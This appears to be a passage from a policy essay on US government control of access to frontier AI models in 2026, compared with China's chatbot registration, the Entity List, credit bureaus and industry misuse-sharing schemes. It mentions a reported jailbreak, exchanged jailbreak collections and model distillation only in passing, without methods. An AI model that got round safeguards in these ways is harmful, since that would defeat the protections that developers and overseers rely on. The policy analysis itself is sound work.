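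These conditions went well beyond the reported jailbreak, which the new classifier addressed directly. The promise about future models also gave the government influence over products that nobody had tested yet, even though the June order had described such cooperation as voluntary.

OpenAI's restriction ended less formally. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, cites an 8 July Axios report that the administration had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6.

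### Who was choosing the customers?

On 17 July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the White House had begun to decide which companies got the newest models, citing two people familiar with the matter. One of them also expected Anthropic and OpenAI to need explicit approval for their partners in future. The White House had just launched Gold Eagle, a programme that works with private companies to find and repair software flaws. A source told CNBC that the programme would put the White House in charge of approving access.

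A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The official told CNBC that meetings and tests were voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the ...".

The denial does not fit the case of Mythos 5, because a cabinet member's letter in June listed the organisations that could have it. It fits GPT-5.6 better, since OpenAI agreed to a request and no public order required it to. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best products overnight and could reasonably have thought it was risky to refuse. The claims about future approvals are weaker evidence because they come from anonymous sources.

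Officials completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Next Web quoted an official who said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". People who had attended meetings about the framework told Axios that it covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either (*Scoop*, 2026). The framework excluded models with downloadable weights. The attendees also said that developers would have to store covered models in high-security environments and log who used them during the government's review. It remained unclear which organisations would count as trusted partners, or whether they could include foreign governments.

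In September, companies were still confused about how the trusted-partner programme worked, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, which described membership as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America. Later that month, the White House wanted to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before Britain's AI Security Institute could test them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The stated reason was that the developers were American. The government's role in controlling access was therefore expanding from customers to foreign safety testers.

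### What remains in December 2026

The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have ended, and GPT-5.6 is no longer limited to approved customers. As far as is publicly known, the June order and the August framework still apply. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unanswered questions about which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

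The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September, has not clearly changed this. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These measures concern how developers control their own models, not which customers get early access, so the accord probably adds to the June arrangements rather than replacing them.

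The Commerce Department body that tests models for the government is meant to be independent, but the White House had recently asked its officials to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press reporting in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If that office also helps choose the trusted partners, it may be harder to tell whether a test result reflects a political preference.

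### The case for acting quickly

The government had good reason to worry about Mythos 5. Anthropic itself said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. If criminals had got hold of it, they could have attacked hospitals or banks before anyone repaired the flaws. Giving it first to organisations that run important systems lets them make repairs before others have access.

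Officials also had information about customers that a developer might lack. Semafor reported that the US had worried about Mythos going to partners too closely linked to China. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. An intelligence agency may know who controls such a company, while a developer mostly sees the documents the company chooses to provide.

Even some opponents accepted that the government should have this kind of power and objected mainly to the procedure. Anthropic wrote in its June statement that officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress thought the action against Mythos might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

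Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the ban on Fable 5. Anthropic warned that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, all developers would have to stop releasing new models, since none can prevent every jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, but its own tests and the government's later decision to lift the ban support it.

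Critics also worry about favouritism. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan complained that appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out" without a law or oversight. The Center for American Progress imagined a president giving one political party early access before an election and refusing the other, though it has no evidence that this happened. However, the administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over the company's work for the military, which made it harder for outsiders to trust an unexplained decision against it.

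Secrecy may also favour large developers, because a small developer cannot prepare for a review without knowing what will trigger it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework, while companies that officials did not invite to the August meetings had to guess what it contained. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers had largely missed the preview and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the text published.

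A US approved-customer list gives defenders extra time only while the best US model is clearly ahead of Chinese models. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which had largely caught up with the US models Fable and GPT-5.6 and beat them on at least one independent test.

### Five questions for an approved-customer list

A list's fairness depends partly on whether people can find out how it works and can get on or off it. Five questions help test this: are the criteria published, does a restriction require a violation, does the list-keeper give reasons, can someone appeal a refusal, and does the restriction expire?

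The US list of June 2026 did badly on all five. The government had published no criteria for Annex A or for OpenAI's 20 customers. In August, Fortune (2026) found that the thresholds and the list of trusted partners were still unknown to the public and much of the industry. The government has good reasons to keep parts of a hacking test secret, because developers could train a model to do badly on it and attackers could learn which abilities worry the government most. Those reasons do not apply to the criteria for partners. The government could publish a rule that partners must run critical infrastructure and secure their accounts, for example, without revealing anything about the test.

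The customers who lost access had not broken any rule. Officials restricted their access because of what the model could do and how someone might misuse it. As with trusted access, this is reasonable for a new and dangerous capability. But a hospital that officials leave off the list has no violation to correct, so it needs another way to show that it should be included.

The government explained why the model could return, but not why one bank was on the list and another was not. In his second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the department had examined "diversion risks", the danger that the model would reach the wrong people.

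Anthropic could apply for licences and negotiate, which it did every day for two weeks. Its customers had no published way to appeal. One company, Legion Legaltech, sued the government on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. Lawsuits against export controls are also difficult because US law exempts most of these decisions from the ordinary rules for reviewing agency actions.

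The restrictions were short-lived, but nothing in the directive required them to be. If it had set an end date, Commerce would have had to justify an extension. Because the restrictions instead applied "until further notice," Anthropic had to negotiate to have them lifted.

### China's registration of generative AI

China controls the release of AI services through a standing registration system. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China must register the service if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most chatbots. A company that uses a model only for its own work does not have to register it.

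The provider applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and submits an assessment of its own model, with information about the training data and its methods for filtering answers. The provincial office examines the documents and tests the model, then sends the case to the national regulator for a decision. Regulators publish the names of registered services and their providers. A company that builds an app on someone else's registered model usually goes through a simpler local procedure.

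A published technical standard sets out much of what regulators look for. A model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it ought to answer. The second limit stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses almost everything. The standard covers political content as well as safety, and the first risk it lists is content that violates "core socialist values". Even a provider that has measured its refusal rates exactly may not know how an official will judge an answer about recent history.

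Registration applies to the provider and the product. After registering a chatbot, the regulator does not choose which hospitals or banks may use it. Under the US approved-customer list, by contrast, officials let a few organisations use a model that was unavailable to the public.

### The Entity List

The Entity List, an older US tool, is much closer to a Chinese blacklist. It names mostly foreign companies, universities and other organisations that cannot receive certain US goods, software or technology unless the supplier has a licence. The Commerce Department publishes every addition in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

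A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who is on the list. It can add an organisation by majority vote, but only if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the organisation is acting against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee therefore does not have to show that anyone has broken a law.

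In January 2025, the US Commerce Department added the Chinese AI developer Zhipu to its Entity List, saying that Zhipu's research was helping to modernise China's armed forces. Zhipu could still release its own models, but a US supplier now needed a licence to sell it controlled chips. Under the published entry, the department would normally refuse one.

A listed organisation can ask the committee to remove it, but the vote must be unanimous. The department added Sandvine, a Canadian company that makes equipment for managing internet traffic, in February 2024 because Egypt was using its products to monitor and censor the web. Sandvine came off the list that October, after it had changed its management and begun to leave dozens of countries with poor human rights records. The process resembles Chinese credit repair, although the US committee has much more freedom to refuse.

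| Question | US approved customers, June 2026 | China's registration of generative AI | US Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the criteria published? | No | Yes, though the political criteria are vague | Yes, in broad terms |
| Is a violation required? | No | No, every covered service must register first | No, a significant risk is enough |
| Are reasons given? | Only general reasons, to the developer | Not clearly required when a model fails the tests | Yes, briefly, though the evidence may be secret |
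| Can a refusal be appealed? | No published route for customers | No special route, though general administrative law may offer one | A listed body can ask for removal, but court review is limited |
| Does it expire? | No fixed date, but it ended within weeks | No fixed term for a registration | No, a listing lasts until the committee removes it |

None of the three gates requires a violation or gives a customer a strong right of appeal. The Entity List is still considerably better than the approved-customer list, because a listed company can find out that it is listed, read a reason and ask for removal. The Commerce Department administers the Entity List under the same export regulations that it used against Anthropic, so its staff already knew how to run a public list with a vote by several departments. That procedure would have been slower, but Commerce could have issued an emergency letter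 first and given other departments two weeks to confirm or cancel it.

China's registration is more predictable than the US list for a developer that accepts its political conditions. It is worse for a developer that wants its chatbot to discuss Chinese politics freely, because better documents will not make such a chatbot acceptable.

### Depending on one gate

Officials in Washington created some of the dangers of a single registry without a central database. Hundreds of millions of people lost access to a model after one letter about foreign nationals, though most had nothing to do with the suspected danger. Hospitals and companies abroad had no other authority to turn to, and Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated by their new dependence on decisions in Washington. The effects of a mistaken order to a developer spread even faster than those of a mistaken Chinese listing,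 because the developer can switch off a hosted model for everyone within hours.

The US system also offered ways to resist that a Chinese company would find hard to use. Anthropic publicly rejected the government's evidence, members of Congress demanded explanations, a private company sued, and Bloomberg published the secret letter within four days. It is unclear which of these, if any, helped end the controls. They may have ended because Anthropic improved its safeguards and made promises about future models, or because officials realised that the original evidence was weak.

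The episode provides little evidence about whether the restrictions made anyone safer. Nobody has published a count of attacks that the ban prevented, and 18 days may be too short to notice a difference. To estimate the benefit, researchers would need to know how many serious flaws the approved organisations repaired before the wider release, and how many of those flaws attackers would otherwise have found.

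It is also too early to judge how officials would use a permanent list. The Chinese lists acquired new purposes over several years. The US list had little time to do so, although the attempt to review models before British testers suggests that it could. It also ended before officials had to deal with an approved organisation that later misused a model, or with a company that reformed and wanted to be added. A government that kept such a list for years would have to handle both, and could not have a cabinet secretary negotiate every case.

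## How lists could be kept by several bodies

Someone on a Chinese blacklist can lose access to flights, loans and contracts because agencies accept one another's findings. By contrast, a user banned by one AI company can often open an account with a rival the same day. Organisations can also take a middle course, keeping their own lists but sharing some information about the people on them. Lenders, card networks and social media companies have done this for years, with mixed results.

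### Four jobs in one registry

A registry can combine four jobs: verifying a person's identity, determining that they committed a violation, storing the record and deciding the restriction. In China several bodies share these jobs, but the rules set the restriction in advance, so an airline does not decide whether to restrict a particular ticket buyer.

AI providers could share identity checks fairly easily, because a passport is genuine or forged whichever company checks it. The main danger is that stored identity data could be stolen. Pape (2026), in *Bank ID vendor traced to a dark web license sale*, reported that the security site KrebsOnSecurity had traced 153 million scans of driving licences to IDScan.net, a company that checks identities for banks and credit unions. Vigna (2026), in *IDscan's breach shines light on vendor risk in the age of AI*, warned of the risk of a whole industry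 relying on a few vendors. An identity firm that deletes each scan after confirming the result would hold much less data that could be stolen.

Providers could also share storage if each record contains enough information for another company to assess it. A useful record would include the rule the user broke, the date, the kind of evidence, an expiry date and where to appeal.

The provider that served the user should normally determine whether a violation occurred, because it has the conversations and account history. Each provider should also decide its own restriction, since the same violation matters more to some companies than to others. A company with a powerful security model needs to know that an applicant has attacked a hospital's network, but it has less reason to care that the applicant once shared a login for a drawing tool.

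### The same number of errors, spread differently

In this illustrative example, twelve AI providers rely on one registry that wrongly lists 0.5 per cent of honest users. Each of those users loses access to all twelve. If each provider instead keeps its own list with the same error rate, and the errors are independent, the share of honest users whom at least one provider wrongly refuses is

1 − 0.995¹² ≈ 5.8 per cent.

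The registry and the separate lists produce the same expected number of wrongful refusals per user, 12 × 0.005 = 0.06. Among a million honest users, the registry bars 5,000 from all twelve providers. The separate lists bar about 58,400 from at least one provider, but only about 1,600 of them from more than one, and almost nobody from all twelve.

Most people would prefer the separate lists, because losing access to one of twelve similar services is a nuisance, while someone who loses access to all twelve may lose their job. But the advantage shrinks if the providers make the same mistakes. If half of each provider's errors came from a common cause, such as an identity firm confusing two people with the same name, about 2,500 honest users in a million would be refused everywhere, even without a registry.

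Separate lists also help real violators. If twelve providers would each need a month to catch a particular violator, the violator could continue for a year by moving from one provider to the next, whereas a shared registry would stop them after the first month.

A third arrangement, in which all twelve providers can add names to a shared list and all must obey it, is worse for honest users than either of these. One company's mistake then cuts a user off from every service. About 58,400 honest users in a million would lose all twelve, and wrongful refusals would rise to about 0.7 per user. Joint punishment in China works this way whenever many agencies can list someone and the others follow automatically.

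### Credit files and the right to dispute them

The three large US credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, store records that lenders send them. Each lender still decides whether to make a loan, and two lenders can reach different decisions about the same person.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people a way to find and challenge errors in their credit reports. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell them and name the bureau that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute an entry. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate and must delete anything it cannot verify. Most negative entries expire after seven years.

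The files still contain errors despite these rights. For a 2012 study, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer and competition law, asked about 1,000 people to check their credit reports. About one in five got at least one error corrected, and about one in 20 had errors serious enough to raise the cost of borrowing. Bureaus usually send a dispute back to the lender that supplied the record, much as Credit China sends objections to the original agency.

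Wrongly matching people to names on a list can do more damage than a wrong entry. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because a TransUnion report marked him as a possible match for a name on a US government list that includes terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. The resulting lawsuit covered 8,185 people with such alerts in their TransUnion files, though the company had sent the alerts to outside businesses for only 1,853 of them. An AI provider that matched banned users by name alone would make the same mistake.

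ChexSystems, a bureau that tells US banks about accounts other banks closed because of unpaid overdrafts or suspected fraud, is a closer precedent for AI bans. The bureau falls under the same law, so a refused customer can see their file and dispute it. It is unclear whether that law would also cover a shared file of people banned by AI companies. A legislature that wanted such a file could settle the question by giving the people listed in it the same rights.

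### The list of terminated merchants

A merchant needs an account with a bank, called an acquirer, to accept card payments. Mastercard runs MATCH, a list of merchants whose acquirers closed their accounts for cause. Its *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) sets out acquirers' duties. According to Tagada, a payments company, acquirers must check the list before approving a merchant, and a merchant can be listed for any of 14 reasons.

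An acquirer has five days after closing a merchant's account to add the merchant to the list, and the entry lasts five years. Kount, a fraud-prevention company, notes that suspicion can be enough for a listing. Another acquirer may still accept the merchant, but ChargebackStop, which helps merchants with disputed payments, says that acquirers refuse most listed applicants. The second acquirer sees a name, business details and a reason code, but can learn little from these about whether the original decision was right.

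A merchant that wants to leave the list early must ask the acquirer that put it there. That acquirer has little to gain from admitting a mistake, and Luqra, another payments company, warns that disputes are hard to resolve without legal help. The credit-reporting law protects individual consumers, so it does not give a company the same right to dispute its entry.

MidMetrics, a company that helps merchants avoid disputed payments, says the housing charity Habitat for Humanity was once listed after criminals gained access to its merchant account and processed transactions through it. The story comes only from the company's blog, but "account data compromise" is a real ground for listing, so a victim of theft can end up on the same list as a fraudster.

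MATCH shows that a private list can exclude someone almost everywhere without a government order. Copying it for AI would be a mistake unless users gained the right to see the evidence against them and to appeal to someone other than the company that banned them. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. If eleven other companies had been required to enforce those bans too, each affected user would have lost access to twelve services while waiting for the appeal.

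### Fingerprints of terrorist content

In 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of digital fingerprints, or hashes, of terrorist images and videos. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, now runs it. When a member finds such a file, it can add the hash to the database, and other members can compare it with what their users upload. Each company decides under its own rules whether to remove a match.

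A video match is easier to check than a merchant listing because the platform has the video and can see whether the uploader is praising an attack or reporting on it. But checking takes staff, so a small platform may remove every match automatically, and its users then depend on a larger company's decision.

Outsiders cannot inspect the database for mistakes or abuse. In lawsuits filed in 2022, adult performers and a competing website alleged that Meta employees had taken bribes to add performers' material to it, to benefit the subscription site OnlyFans. Meta and OnlyFans denied this. A performer who suspected that their material had been added had no simple way to find out, because the database does not notify the people whose posts it affects. An independent auditor with access could have checked within days.

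### What AI companies tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes three categories of information: weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and dangerous capabilities. Members may share information about "potential threat actors", so the agreement can cover particular attackers as well as techniques.

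The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, among other things. The Forum plans a trial with non-member companies. Its published descriptions do not include a shared list of banned users or any duty to refuse someone another member has banned.

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation. Each company may see only part of a distillation campaign. A reseller might send 10,000 ordinary-looking requests to each of five providers, and none would notice much until they compared network addresses or payment details.

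Anthropic also shares some information outside the Forum. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it said it had given intelligence from its investigations to authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". The publication covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber attacks, scams and attempts to copy its models. Other developers can look for the same methods in their own records without accepting Anthropic's judgement about a particular person.

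Newer projects also focus on threats and flaws. In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*. A month later an alliance that includes the chipmaker NVIDIA announced a Shared AI Findings Exchange, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

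### Antitrust and privacy limits

Competition law makes companies cautious about refusing customers jointly. Rivals that agree to refuse a customer may be taking part in a group boycott, which US law can treat as illegal even when they have a good motive. A company that receives a warning and decides for itself is safer, although lawyers may still worry about how competitors shared the information.

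*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) asks for clearer guidance on what companies may share. Meserole, who directs the Forum, told Congress that members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes these remarks and lists data that companies could usefully exchange, including account indicators, network origins and hashed prompts. The article argues that antitrust fears are a central obstacle to sharing, but it comes from the Law Reform Institute, which advised on a bill to remove those fears. Companies may also have commercial reasons to withhold what they know about customers.

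US agencies have made the law harder to interpret. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explained that they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026.

The bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would protect companies that share information in good faith about certain AI security risks, including help with biological or cyber weapons and the copying of models by China and a few other countries. It would mostly not cover ordinary scams or shared logins. A company that relied on the protection would have to prove its good faith and limit other uses of the information it received.

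The protection for sharing information does not extend to boycotts. But a separate clause would let companies agree to limit the "use" of AI if they notified the Justice Department first, and the sentence on boycotts does not refer to that clause. Companies might therefore argue that they could jointly refuse a dangerous customer. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists boycotts among the things that would stay illegal, so the sponsors probably do not intend to allow joint refusals. Congress should clarify the wording, because the Justice Department would keep the notices secret and an excluded customer might never learn of the agreement.

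A wider exemption would be politically difficult. Senators tried to add one for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration saw the request as a way to keep out competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. These critics were mainly worried about companies agreeing to slow development, which would restrict competition much more than sharing a warning about a stolen account.

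An antitrust exemption would not settle privacy questions. A 2015 US law on sharing cyber threats requires companies to remove personal information not directly related to a threat, but the new bill does not. In Europe, a company needs a legal ground to share a record about an identifiable user, and the rules are stricter when the record concerns a crime. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's score counts as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. An AI misuse alert that every provider followed automatically could also count as one, though real human review by each provider would reduce that risk.

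### Checking customers before they start

Some providers already ask for identity documents. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify their identity before using some of its advanced models through its API. One person's document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which slows a banned customer's return under a new company name. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to ask some users for government identity documents and, in some cases, a selfie.

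Companies that rent out computing power could also check customers. These checks matter for downloadable models, because someone who needs hundreds of expensive chips will usually have to rent them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large training projects. In May 2025 the department published a list of warning signs for companies that deal in advanced chips to look for, such as a new customer whose location or ownership is hard to confirm. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the department control remote use of restricted chips as well as their export.

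These checks would be more likely to catch a shell company training a large model than a person running a small model at home. They would also give cloud companies sensitive information about customers who have done nothing wrong. It makes sense to require the checks only above a high threshold of computing power, and to require providers to investigate a warning sign before refusing service.

### Proving a status without showing the record

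A digital credential can let someone prove one fact without handing over a full personal record. A professional body might check that an engineer works in security and put a signed statement on the engineer's phone. An AI provider could then confirm the statement by checking the signature, without receiving the engineer's name, address or employment history. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, approved a new version of its standard for such credentials in May 2025. A 2024 EU regulation requires member states to offer residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026.

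Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a related tool in 2024, called a personhood credential. An issuer gives each person only one. When the person signs up for a service, the credential produces a code that stays the same for that service but differs from the codes for other services. If a banned user tries to open a second account, the credential produces the same code and the provider recognises them. Two providers cannot match their codes, so they cannot combine their records of that person.

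This would fix much of the weakness in a company's own list without creating a common registry. A violator could still go to another provider, because the feature that protects honest users from tracking also hides violators. The issuer could help by withdrawing a credential after a very serious finding, but that would give it some of the power of a central list-keeper. People can also sell or lend their credentials, and those without accepted documents may not get one.

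A user's privacy depends on who issues the credential as well as on what it hides. In July 2025, China introduced rules for a national online identity service that lets people verify themselves to a website without giving it their real name and identity number. However, the state runs the service, so the police can still identify a user who is anonymous to the website. Several competing issuers, such as banks, universities and professional bodies, would reduce this risk and let someone rejected by one issuer apply to another.

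### Three designs compared

Under the third design, a provider that catches a violator sends an alert, and each other provider must confirm the alert before acting on it. Suppose each of the twelve providers still wrongly finds 0.5 per cent of honest users in violation, and each of the others confirms one in ten false alerts and nine in ten true ones. The figures in the table are illustrative, and those for honest users are per million.

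| | One state registry | Separate company lists | Shared alerts with confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest users refused by all twelve | 5,000 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Total wrongful refusals | 60,000 | 60,000 | About 124,000 |
| Other providers open to a violator whom one has caught | None | 11 | About 1 |
| Appeal | One appeal can restore everything, but the state judges its own finding | A separate appeal to each company that refused the user | An appeal to the sender can correct the alert, and each recipient can disagree |
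| Main abuse of power | A government shuts out its critics | A company drops a customer unfairly, but rivals can accept them | Companies copy one another, or a government presses them to issue alerts |

Alerts cause twice as many wrongful refusals as separate lists, because some false findings spread. They also leave a violator a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one of the other eleven providers open. But they close most of the gaps without shutting honest people out of everything. That advantage disappears if providers confirm every alert without checking it, because the system then becomes the shared list, in which any company's mistake shuts a user out of all twelve services.

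An alert is hardest to confirm when the user is new. If the user is an existing customer, the provider can search its own records for the reported conduct, but it has no records about an applicant. It could ask the sender for evidence, which exposes more private information, or give the applicant ordinary access while it withholds trusted access. Giving only ordinary access suits most alerts better. But if an alert described a credible plan to kill people, providers would have to share the evidence quickly and refuse access while they reviewed it.

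A user also needs to know that an alert exists. The sender could notify them unless this would endanger an investigation, and an outside body could hear appeals that the sender rejects. If the user wins an appeal, the sender should have to notify every recipient, and each recipient should have a short deadline to reconsider. Alerts should expire unless the sender renews them with a reason, so that an old suspicion does not count against someone at every new provider.

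Government pressure remains a danger even when companies divide the work. An official could ask a large developer to send an alert about a journalist, and smaller companies might accept it because they trust the developer or lack the staff to investigate. An auditor could look for this by checking the evidence behind a random sample of alerts. The auditor could also publish how often each recipient disagrees with the sender, since a recipient that has confirmed thousands of alerts without rejecting any is probably not reading them.
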